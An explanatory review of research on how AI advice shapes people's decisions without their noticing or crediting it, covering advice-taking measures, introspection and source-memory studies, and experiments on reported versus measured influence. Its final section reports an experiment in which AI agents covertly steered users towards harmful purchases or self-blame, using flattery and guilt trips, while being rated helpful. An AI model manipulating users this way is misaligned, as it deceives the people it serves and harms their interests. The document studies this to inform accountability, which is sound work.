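# Unattributed AI influence on human judgment and who is accountable for it

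## What unattributed influence is and how advice-taking is measured

People increasingly make decisions after an AI system has suggested an answer, drafted a text or done part of the analysis. They often cannot say how much it influenced them, and some present its arguments as their own. Unattributed influence is an effect of AI output on a person's decision that the person does not notice, misremembers as their own thinking, or leaves out when explaining the decision. It matters because institutions rely on these explanations. They treat a signed recommendation as evidence that someone exercised judgment, and the signer is usually accountable for it.

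In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative, working with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Several choices in the evaluation had no single right answer, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). A coin flip that the analysts did not know about decided which option the agent would favour (its lean).

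An analyst whose agent leaned towards hectares would typically hear an honest case for that measure, adopt it, and later justify it to the researchers with the agent's argument, without mentioning the agent. On the analytical choices, participants went with the agent's lean 86% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. More than three quarters repeated the agent's talking points when they justified their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. If the coin flip had given their agents the opposite lean, many of the same people would presumably have defended yield per dollar.

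The analyst might not mention the agent for any of three reasons. The analyst may never have noticed that the agent helped make hectares look like the obvious measure. Or the analyst may have noticed at the time but later misremembered the agent's argument as a product of their own experience. This would be an error in what psychologists call source monitoring, the process by which people judge where a memory or idea came from. Or the analyst may remember the agent's part but leave it out because the question asked for reasons, and "the agent suggested it" does not sound like one.

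Open reliance differs from all of these because a reader can see the influence and check it. An analyst who writes "I used yield per hectare on the agent's recommendation" may have been influenced just as much, but has disclosed it. An analyst who knows that the client forbids AI and removes the traces is deliberately concealing the influence. Concealment differs from ordinary non-reporting in intent, which is hard to establish from the document because both can leave the same gap.

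The agent may have persuaded the analyst with good reasons, or the analyst may have deferred without much thought. Either can happen regardless of what the analyst later remembers or forgets. Someone who weighs a sound argument carefully and then honestly forgets whose it was has exercised judgment and only failed to credit a source, whereas someone who accepts a suggestion with little thought has not exercised much judgment, even if they remember accepting it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open which their participants did. They found that participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, which counts against wholesale forgetting, but a participant could remember choosing hectares without remembering why.

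### The judge-advisor system

The simplest way to study influence is to ask people how much the AI affected them. That gives their reported influence, which is not much use for influence that they missed or forgot. Psychologists who study advice therefore look at behaviour. Their standard set-up is the judge-advisor system, in which one person (the judge) makes the decision after receiving a suggestion from another source (the advisor). The judge alone has the final say. A round goes like this:

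1. The judge sees the task and gives a first estimate.
2. The judge receives the advice.
3. The judge gives a final estimate, which may be the same as the first.

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, used this set-up in a forecasting game in which 69 participants played city managers. In one task they had to forecast the number of applications to a municipal grant program. Suppose that a participant first says 100, the advice is 160, and the participant's final forecast is 130. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

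weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first) = (130 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 0.5

A weight of 0 means that the judge did not move, and a weight of 1 means that the judge adopted the advice outright. Negative weights occur when people move away from the advice, and weights above 1 when they overshoot it. Rearranging the formula turns the final estimate into a weighted average:

final = (1 − w) × first + w × advice

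The weight can be read as a measure of trust only if the judge combines the two opinions as a Bayesian would. In that case, w = r / (1 + r), where r is the precision the judge ascribes to the advice divided by the precision of their own prior view. A weight of 0.5 means r = 1, so the judge trusts the advice as much as their own view. A weight of 0.4 means r is about 0.67.

The ratio can also become extreme or undefined when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the advice in the example had been 102 and the participant had moved to 110, the weight would be 5. If the advice had been 100, the formula would divide by zero, even though hearing their own number repeated may make participants much more confident in it. Researchers handle this in different ways. Liu and Sinchaisri dropped rounds where the advice and first estimate were less than five units apart, and limited the remaining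 weights to the range from 0 to 1. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, allowed weights from -5 to 5 to capture people who ended up more confident than the advice.

The best-known finding in this literature is egocentric discounting, in which people usually give their own view more weight than the advice. One explanation is that people know their own reasons but not the advisor's. Another is that they think they are better than the advisor. The size of the discount varies with how much people know, how uncertain they are and how expert the advisor seems.

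Whether the forecasting game shows egocentric discounting depends on how one averages. These are the weights when participants saw advice from a single source:

| Label on the advice | Weight of advice, averaged over participants | Pooled weight (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI (the city's own system) | 0.38 | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) |
| Personal AI (an outside assistant) | 0.41 | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) |
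| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) |

The first column shows the usual discount and the second does not, although both come from essentially the same forecasts. The pooled method fits one weight to all the rounds, and rounds with a large gap between first forecast and advice have the most influence on the fit. If someone ignores advice that is 10 units away and moves 70 units towards advice that is 100 units away, the plain average of the two weights is 0.35, but the pooled weight is 0.69. So participants in the game seem to have moved proportionally further when the advice was far from their first forecast, possibly because many of those first forecasts were loosely held guesses. A single figure for "the weight people give to AI" therefore means little without the averaging rule.

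The evidence for differences between AI and human advisors is even weaker. None of the paired comparisons between sources was statistically significant. The sources also appeared on different tasks in a fixed order, and the "AI" advice was numbers the researchers had written in advance. The game had no group that received no advice, so some of the movement may come from people reconsidering the problem. Liu and Sinchaisri asked participants afterwards how much they had relied on each source but analysed only behaviour, so the weights don't show whether anyone noticed how far they had moved.

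Many decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, are yes-or-no. The crudest measure of advice-taking in these cases is agreement, meaning how often the final answer matches the advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that agreement doesn't distinguish people who followed the AI from people who would have given the same answer anyway. The switch fraction avoids this problem by measuring how often people who initially disagree with the AI change to its answer. Suppose a loan officer judges 100 applications, initially agrees with the AI on 70, and switches to its answer on 12 of the other 30. Final agreement is 82%, which could look like heavy deference, but the switch fraction is 40%.

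In the analyst trial, analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of the cases where the agent argued for the other side, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German press report.

### Whether to use advice, and then how much

An average weight of 0.4 could mean that everyone moved 40% of the way toward the advice, or that half the judges ignored it and the other half moved 80% of the way. Vodrahalli and colleagues argue that the second is closer to the truth. In their two-step activation-integration model, people first decide whether to use the advice, then how much weight to give it.

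They tested this on more than 1,100 crowdworkers, who used a sliding scale to answer questions with two possible answers, such as which of two cities a photograph showed or whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic. Participants then saw advice next to an icon of either a person or a computer. Both groups received the same advice, which was the average of about 50 earlier human participants' answers. In the main experiments, the researchers told both groups that the source was 80% accurate. They counted a person as "activated" on a question if the person moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its width.

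The label on the advice changed how often participants revised their answers. On the city photographs, they revised 54.5% of their answers after AI advice and 48.2% after human advice. On sarcasm the order reversed, with 34.0% for AI and 39.8% for humans. This fits their expectation that AI would do better on the photographs and people would do better on sarcasm. When participants did revise their answers, there was no significant difference between the conditions in how much they changed them, on any of the four tasks. This doesn't prove that there is no difference, but the result held up reasonably well when the researchers repeated the experiments in the UK and Asia.

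A smaller test had a similar result. In it, 37 dermatologists decided from an image whether to biopsy a skin lesion, and they revised just under 30% of their answers whichever label the advice carried. More experienced doctors were less likely to revise an answer, but experience had no significant effect on how much doctors changed the answers they revised.

More recent work with written AI analysis also finds that many people do not change their beliefs. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants answered, read an AI system's analysis and answered again. Their belief did not change in 59.0% of cases, rose in 35.9% and fell in 5.1%. The two-step model would predict this large share of unchanged beliefs, but the reason for them is unclear. Some participants may have ignored the analysis, while others may have read it closely and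 found nothing new. Someone already at the far end of the slider also cannot move any further towards advice that agrees with them.

The researchers infer the model's first step, "deciding to use advice," from the movement of a slider. People can move the slider without knowing why, so in cases of unattributed influence this step may not be the conscious decision that its name suggests, one a person could remember and report.

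Outside the laboratory, people also have to obtain advice before they can use it, and someone who does so at least knows that they consulted something. Liu and Sinchaisri made participants type a code within ten seconds to see the personal AI's forecast. Participants obtained the forecast in about half of the rounds with a four-character code and in under a third of those with a ten-character code. Twenty of the 69 never obtained it when a code was required.

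### What the design assumes

Weight of advice and switch fraction can be measured only if the person formed a judgment before the advice arrived and can recognise the advice as advice. A laboratory round meets both conditions because the participant enters a number and then sees another number labelled as advice. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, undermine these conditions. In a long exchange, the user's contributions and the model's become hard to separate, and the model can shape how the user frames a problem well before it recommends anything.

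Autocomplete suggestions appear mid-sentence, while the writer is still working out what to say, so there is no first estimate to put into the formula. A few grey words after the cursor also look like a typing aid, not an opinion. Similarly, a reader who first encounters a document through its summary has no earlier view of it, and a summary that omits the strongest objection can influence the reader's judgment without recommending anything. To form an independent first judgment, the reader would have to read the original, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

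The analysts mostly lacked a first judgment too. KIberblick reports that on 77% of the decisions the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one, and that on 39% the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Researchers could make everyone commit to an answer first, but that would change the influence they are trying to measure. People would then have an answer to defend and a starting point of their own, where otherwise the agent's opinion might serve as the anchor (the first figure or opinion a person meets, which pulls later judgment towards it). Laboratory weights may therefore understate the influence of AI in ordinary work, where nobody asks for a first estimate. The coin flips avoided this problem because the researchers could compare analysts whose agents leaned in different directions without knowing what any of them thought beforehand.

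The assumption that people can recognise advice as advice is even weaker when they work with agents. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual division of work, in which the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. In separate research on coding sessions, Anthropic used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions and attribute each one to the user or to its model, Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write and which commands to run.

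Carrying out a data analysis can involve choices that change the result. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) notes that AI agents choose the variables and statistical models, which observations to keep, and which findings to emphasize. An agent may make such a choice inside a script and return a finished estimate. An analyst who does not know there was a choice about which observations to drop cannot have an initial judgment about it, and has no advice to remember or report.

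## Why people misjudge what shaped their decisions

The analysts in Anthropic's trial remembered most of their decisions but rarely mentioned the agent when they explained them. Psychologists had found similar gaps in people's explanations decades earlier. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgments. When asked why they chose something, people look for a plausible reason, much as they would to explain a stranger's choice, and sincerely report it as the cause.

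In the best-known experiment, 52 passersby in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no. Unlike knit or sheerness, a stocking's position on a table doesn't sound like a reason to prefer it.

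Another of their experiments is closer to advice, because the participants remembered what had influenced them. 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". The researchers expected "ocean-moon" to prompt the answer Tide. Across the eight pairs tested, memorising a relevant pair doubled the frequency of the associated answer, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

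When the researchers asked directly, about a third of the students did say that the words had probably affected them. But these answers were a poor guide to the real effect. For some target words, no students reported an influence, and for others, the number who did was more than double the researchers' estimate of how many had been influenced.

If people explain themselves from general theories, an outsider with the same theories should do just as well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a file about a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five facts, including whether she had spilled coffee during her interview and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how each fact had affected their ratings. Observers who never saw the file guessed how facts like these would affect them. These are the correlations, where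 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation:

| Judgment | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | -0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants and observers were both right about what influenced judgments of intelligence, where most people know that good academic credentials count. On the other qualities, participants' reports were close to the observers' guesses and far from the truth. But each correlation rests on only five facts and on group averages that could hide individuals who did know what had influenced them. Critics later argued that the study used the wrong statistical tests, and a reanalysis of the data found evidence that participants had some access to their own reasons.

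### Defending a choice one did not make

In the stocking experiment, a shopper who credited the knit might have been partly right, since position may not have been the only cause. Johansson, Hall and colleagues removed this possibility in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). Participants looked at two photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one. The researcher then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On some rounds, the researcher used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead.

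Participants missed most of the swaps and explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Some cited features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Those features cannot have caused the choice, so these participants must have constructed at least some of their reasons afterward. Johansson and Hall use the term "choice blindness" for the failure to notice the swap.

The experiment shows that a fluent and specific justification is weak evidence of how someone decided. It doesn't show how advice changes decisions, because the swap happened after the decision. Choosing between two strangers' faces is also low-stakes, and people might notice a swap more often when they have thought hard about the options or expect to live with the result.

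### How far the criticism goes

Some philosophers doubt that the stocking experiment tested introspection, the observation of one's own mental processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On this view, a shopper could accurately observe herself comparing textures and settling on a pair without knowing that the pair's position had biased the comparison.

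The distinction seems right, and it makes "people cannot introspect" too broad a conclusion. But it does little to support the shopper's explanation. Someone who relies on a signed recommendation usually wants to know what produced it, including causes the signer could not observe.

Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have sounded silly. They also acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would have an effect were no better than the participants'. They add that the experiments don't show that people could never report their reasons accurately, for instance with training or if interrupted in the middle of a decision.

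*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence against the pessimistic view. The researchers recruited 300 people for each of three studies. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or pairs of movies, each described by nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a movie's plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices.

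Reported and estimated weights matched well, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for movies. About half the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the average correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82. Participants also passed the test of real self-knowledge that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed, because they were more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices and could earn money for accuracy.

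These results are compatible with the stocking experiment. Morris and colleagues showed every attribute on the screen with a label, and each was a respectable reason to prefer a home or a movie. In the stocking experiment, position on the table had no label and was not a respectable reason to prefer a pair. AI advice could have both kinds of influence. An analyst may know quite precisely how much weight she gave to comparing regions fairly, but not that she gave it so much weight because the agent brought it up first.

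### Estate agents and the listing price

Experience might help, since professionals know what should drive their judgments. Northcraft and Neale tested this in 1987 by having estate agents and students tour a house for sale and estimate its value. They gave participants different listing prices to see whether the price would anchor their estimates.

The listing price moved the agents' estimates as much as the students', even though the agents had an average of seven to nine years of experience, as Requarth recounts in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (2026). He writes that the students admitted this influence, while the agents largely denied it and insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment. But according to a retelling on the New Zealand news site interest.co.nz, most people in both groups said that the price had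 no effect on them (81% of the agents and 63% of the non-experts).

A later field experiment found some benefit from experience. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports an anchoring index of 67% for estate agents and 86% for undergraduates. The index is the gap between the typical estimates of people shown a high listing price and people shown a low one, as a percentage of the gap between the two prices. If the listing prices were $100,000 apart, the agents' typical estimates would be about $67,000 apart and the students' about $86,000 apart.

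A listing price usually carries some information about what a house is worth, so valuers who move towards it aren't necessarily making a mistake. Denying that the price influenced them is a bigger problem, because a client who hears that the valuation rests only on the house and the neighbourhood will mistake it for an independent check on the asking price.

Nisbett and Wilson's theory suggests why professionals might deny such influence more often. Professionals learn in training which reasons should guide their judgments. When they follow those reasons, their reports should be fairly accurate, and Nisbett and Wilson cite some evidence of this among stockbrokers and clinical psychologists. But professionals can give the same reasons even when something else influenced them.

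Warning people about anchoring may not help much. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an online record of replications, lists two studies in which a warning did not reduce the effect, although at least one of them tested starting points people came up with themselves.

### How people work out where an idea came from

A person who correctly notices at the time that advice moved them can still lose track of it later. The standard account of how this happens is the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, set out. Its central claim is that memories do not carry labels recording their origin. People infer the origin from what the memory is like, using cues such as these, which *Monitoring what is real* describes:

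- sensory detail, such as colour or the pitch of a voice
- context, such as the time and place
- meaning and emotional quality
- traces of mental effort, such as reasoning or imagining.

If someone remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, they may conclude they heard it on the radio. Memories of things people saw or heard tend to have more sensory detail and context, while memories of their own ideas tend to have more traces of mental effort. These differences hold only on average, so people sometimes mistake a vividly imagined event for a real one, or a half-heard remark for their own thought.

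People also guess where an idea came from based on what they know about the possible sources. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. The same guesswork could easily mislead an expert. An agronomist who remembers a sound argument about crop yields but not where it came from may assume she thought of it herself, because her expertise makes that very plausible.

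Source memory, the ability to remember where information came from, suffers when sources are similar in appearance or meaning, according to *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*. A colleague's suggestion in a meeting comes with a voice, a face and a room, whereas a chatbot's suggestion is text on the same screen as the user's other work. It also concerns the user's own problem, often in words taken from the prompt, and once pasted into a report it appears in the same font as everything else.

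Polished writing may make it harder for people to tell which ideas were theirs. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Memory Gap* that people can mistake the ease of reading a text for a sign that they produced it. In their experiment, using a chatbot made people worse at remembering, a week later, which ideas had been their own. Effort is also an unreliable cue, because users who thought hard about a problem will remember doing so even if the AI supplied the answer.

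Some AI tools leave better cues than others. A person can remember opening a chat window, typing a question and waiting for the reply. Accepting three grey words of autocomplete in the middle of a sentence leaves much less to remember. If the framework is right, people should be more likely to forget that words came from autocomplete than that an answer came from a chatbot they asked.

### Unconscious plagiarism

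Psychologists use the term cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism, for remembering an idea but mistaking it for one's own. Brown and Murphy introduced the standard way to measure it in 1989. Groups of four took turns naming examples of a category. Each person then tried to recall their own examples, and finally to think of ones nobody had given. According to a summary quoted in The Marginalian (2014), 75% of participants claimed at least one of someone else's examples as their own in the recall task, and 70% repeated an old example as new.

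These percentages count anyone who made at least one error, so they are a poor measure of how many of a person's ideas came from others. Brown and Murphy may also have inflated them by requiring participants to give a fixed number of answers. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) point out in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* that some people may have knowingly written down other people's examples to reach the total.

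Perfect and Stark (2012) avoided this problem in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* by letting participants leave blanks. Students in groups of four suggested unusual uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe. They then imagined some of the ideas, wrote down three improvements to others, and did not see the rest again. A week later, they tried to recall their own original ideas.

Each treatment covered 12 ideas that had come from other people. In the first experiment, which 27 students completed, participants wrongly claimed as their own an average of 0.3 of the 12 ideas they had not seen again, 0.5 of the 12 they had imagined, and about 1.4 of the 12 they had improved. Of all the improved ideas that participants listed as their own, about 37% had come from someone else.

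The effect was the same whether the students had improved the ideas for themselves or for an older adult, so personal relevance does not seem to be the cause. Perfect and Stark think improving an idea leaves much the same traces of mental effort as inventing one. In earlier experiments by the same group, improving ideas twice led to as many as 13 times the usual number of errors, and offering money for accuracy did not remove the effect.

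Institutions often want people to rework AI drafts instead of accepting them unchanged. Reworking a draft requires more judgment, but it may also leave people more convinced that the underlying ideas were their own.

People sometimes credit others with their own ideas. Hollins and colleagues asked some participants to recall their partner's ideas, which earlier researchers had rarely done, and found that people attributed their own ideas to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's. Both errors became more common after a delay. An earlier experiment by Perfect, Field and Jones found the same pattern for ideas that people had left alone, but the reverse for ideas they had improved. People might therefore credit AI with too much when they only read its suggestions, and credit themselves with too much when they edit them.

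People can also plagiarise from a computer. In the experiments in *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), participants took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and they plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had. The program only found words, and the higher rate may be due more to the puzzle task than to the kind of partner.

It can also be hard to tell borrowing from coincidence. *In Search of Inadvertent Plagiarism* (1998) describes an experiment in which participants repeated real examples of a category more often than chance would predict, but did not repeat made-up ones. This suggests people may be less likely to reproduce something unusual without noticing. Many arguments AI systems give are standard ones a competent professional could have thought of alone, so a matching argument in someone's report doesn't prove it came from the AI.

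### What this predicts for AI advice

Suppose an agent recommends measuring yield per hectare and an analyst agrees. If a colleague asks her about it a minute later, she will probably remember that the agent recommended it. She may still be wrong about how much the recommendation mattered, because that depends on what she would have chosen without it, and she can't remember a choice she never made. This failure of introspection is already present when she decides.

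If the colleague asks six months later, the analyst may have forgotten that the agent raised the point at all. That would be a failure of source memory, which a saved transcript could correct. The transcript would help much less with the first mistake, because it records what the agent recommended, not what the analyst would have done without the recommendation.

People can overestimate or underestimate how much something influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson describe an unpublished experiment in which 60 students guessed how people would behave on average, some of them after learning how one person had behaved. The effect of this information ranged from very large to none, but the students reported relying on it moderately every time. People's reports of AI influence may similarly reflect their beliefs about AI. Someone who thinks chatbots are persuasive may report an influence that never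 occurred, while a professional who believes she decides on the evidence may not notice a large influence.

People can also fail to remember that they changed their minds. In an experiment by Goethals and Reckman, described by Nisbett and Wilson, high school students gave their opinions on busing, the policy of transporting pupils between districts to integrate schools by race. A week or two later, they discussed it in groups with a student who was secretly working for the researchers and had persuasive arguments ready for the other side. Most of those who had supported busing turned against it.

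The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers. On average, the former supporters remembered having opposed busing all along. Students who had not taken part in the discussion recalled their opinions accurately. None of the persuaded students said the discussion had changed their position, although some said it had supported what they already thought.

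If AI arguments work the same way, asking people whether an AI changed their mind will miss some of the largest changes. Unlike the shoppers who favoured the stockings on the right, these students had heard arguments, and some may have changed their minds for good reasons. We can't tell from the students' mistaken memories which of them had thought the arguments through.

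## Advice experiments that compare measured with reported influence

Several research groups have compared how AI advice affected people's decisions with what those people said about its effect. Participants in these experiments could see that they were getting advice, unlike an analyst whose AI agent makes a choice inside a script.

Some of the researchers asked participants whether the advice had influenced them. Others asked whether it was helpful, whether participants trusted the advisor, or which kind of advisor they preferred. A shopper can distrust a salesperson, or call the sales pitch unhelpful because it told her nothing new, and still know that it sold her the coat. She denies its influence only if she says that it made no difference.

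### Denying the influence

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, ran a test soon after ChatGPT's release. They asked the chatbot several times whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five, and got arguments for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others. They then gave these arguments as advice to 767 participants, according to *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement*, a summary by the Bavarian research institute bidt. Each participant read one argument and judged a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one.

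Participants tended to side with the argument they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Yet 80% said it had not influenced their answers, according to the press release in Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of unnoticed influence than it seems. Suppose 60% of people who read an argument for the sacrifice approve of it, compared with 40% of those who read an argument against it. That difference could come from as few as 20 in every 100 people, whose answer depends on which argument they read. The other 80 would give the same answer whichever argument they read, and could truthfully say that the argument made no difference.

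The researchers also asked participants what they would have answered without the argument, which is a better test. They had assigned the arguments at random, so without any advice the two groups should have given about the same answers. But the answers participants imagined giving still leaned towards the argument they had read. As a group, they had not subtracted enough of its influence, although this comparison can't show which individuals were wrong.

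### Deferring to the AI or weighing its reasons

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) point out that the trolley experiment used fixed texts about a dilemma that few people face. They also wanted to know whether people who follow AI advice are convinced by its reasons or defer to it, though people often do some of both. Deferring, in their sense, means treating the advisor's word as a reason in itself, as most of us do when a physicist tells us that there are more than four phases of matter.

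Their first study used six everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding a buyer who would pay $300. The 189 British participants read four sentences of advice for each dilemma. The advice favoured the selfish option in every dilemma for some participants and the generous option in every dilemma for others. GPT-4o wrote all of it, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from a philosopher with a PhD.

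People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly on a 100-point slider. Whether the advice was labeled as coming from a philosopher or an AI had no detectable effect on their answers, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100).

In the second study, 490 participants first judged a dilemma and then tried an "AdviceAI" that the researchers had instructed to be either useful or useless. One useless reply, to someone whose teammates were not doing their share of a group project, recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated the quality of the useful version at 38 and the useless one at -33, on a scale from -50 to 50.

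Everyone then read a piece of ordinary advice from the first study, supposedly by the same AdviceAI, and judged the dilemma again. Their answers changed by 18.5 points on average, and people who had used the useless version changed theirs about as much as the others. This is probably higher than usual, because the researchers deliberately chose two dilemmas on which advice had already worked well.

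This finding counts against one kind of deference, following an advisor because of its track record. The third study tested another kind by giving participants a recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or obviously absurd ones. The advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, and absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to defer on each answer separately, and do so if the advice seems good enough.

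A bare recommendation can also prompt people to think of reasons themselves. Most people can see why they should keep a promise to an uncle without an AI explaining it. A participant who read "sell it to your uncle", thought about the promise and moved the slider would have exercised some judgment, even though the AI gave no argument.

When one option is provably worse, it is easier to rule out that an AI persuaded people to choose it with good reasons. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30 points.

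There is no sound overall case for the worse fund, so people the chatbot steered towards it either deferred to the chatbot or accepted a bad argument, which some may have considered carefully. Human advisors with a financial incentive also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less effectively than the chatbot.

### Influence from advice that people rate poorly

People can rate advice poorly and still move their answers towards it. In the first study by Landes and colleagues, participants rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100 and the generous advice at 79. In the second study, the selfish advice changed answers by 22 points on average and the generous advice by 15. Perhaps many people had started near the generous end of the slider and so had more room to move the other way.

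Amazon shows shoppers an AI-generated summary of customer reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared the influence of such summaries with that of the reviews. The 278 participants, all in the United States, imagined buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, they read the description, then either the summary or four reviews, and then whichever they had not yet seen. After each step, they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it, both on five-point scales.

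The researchers edited real summaries to make positive and negative versions. On average, reading a summary moved both ratings about 0.6 points towards its verdict. Summaries had more influence when they were negative and when participants read them before the reviews. But when a summary and the reviews disagreed, participants moved more towards the reviews.

After each product, participants ranked the description, summary and reviews by how helpful they had been. Participants ranked the summary above the reviews only 15.6% of the time, but Wang and colleagues calculate that the summary had more influence than the reviews in 27% to 28% of cases. The researchers call this "unrecognized reliance".

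The ranking is weak evidence of that, because a source can be helpful without changing a rating. Suppose a shopper gives a camera 3 out of 5, raises her rating to 4 after reading a glowing summary, then reads glowing reviews and stays at 4. By the researchers' measure, the summary moved her by one point and the reviews by zero. She might still reasonably find the reviews more helpful, because they added detail and confirmed the summary. When the summary and reviews agreed, ratings stayed the same after people read the reviews in over 40% of cases.

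The size of the mismatch is also unclear. Wang and colleagues report that the summary had the larger influence about 28% of the time. They give nearly the same figure for how often the summary had the larger influence but participants ranked the reviews higher. Both figures could be right only if participants almost never ranked the summary higher when it had moved them more. That would be surprising, because participants who ranked the summary higher tended to have moved further towards it, with a correlation of about 0.24. The same was true of the reviews, so people had some idea of what had moved them. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

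The advisor people prefer can also be a poor guide to which one influences them more. People sometimes prefer human advisors to AI ones, but Musso, in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, notes that this preference may not show how they use the advice they get. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments in which 1,176 people received investment recommendations from ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed the AI's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when participants could choose their advisor, most chose the professional. The paper's explanation is that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations.

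If so, people prefer human advisors partly because they expect the AI's advice to be worse. An investor who expects bad advice from an AI but finds it sensible when she reads it has changed her mind about the AI, and she may know exactly how much its recommendation affected her portfolio.

### Helpful ratings for harmful advice

People can also think highly of an advisor that is working against them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025; published in PNAS in 2026), Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested this with 233 participants. Each considered three hypothetical problems, either about purchases or about emotional matters such as a conflict with another person. Every problem had one option the researchers considered best and three they considered harmful, such as buying an excessive product or blaming oneself.

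Participants rated the options, discussed the problem with an AI agent and rated the options again. Some talked to a neutral agent instructed to benefit the user. Others talked to an agent instructed to covertly push a harmful option. A third group talked to an agent that had the same harmful instructions and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattering charm and guilt trips.

| Type of decision and agent | Switched to a harmful option | Found the agent helpful | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive |
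|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Financial, hidden aim | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial, hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional, neutral | 12.8% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Emotional, hidden aim | 42.3% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Emotional, hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

The first column gives shares of decisions and the other two give shares of participants. The paper's abstract gives different figures for financial decisions (35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the hidden aim), which would reduce the hidden aim's effect from about 33 percentage points to about 27, still a large effect. The tactics added almost nothing to the share of harmful switches, although they may have made the agent easier to detect in financial decisions.

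Sabour and colleagues take the high helpfulness ratings as a sign that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. The ratings do suggest that most participants missed the agent's motive, but they could have missed it and still noticed that the agent influenced them. For example, a participant could recognize that the AI talked her into the subscription and be glad it did, mistakenly believing that it was acting in her interest.

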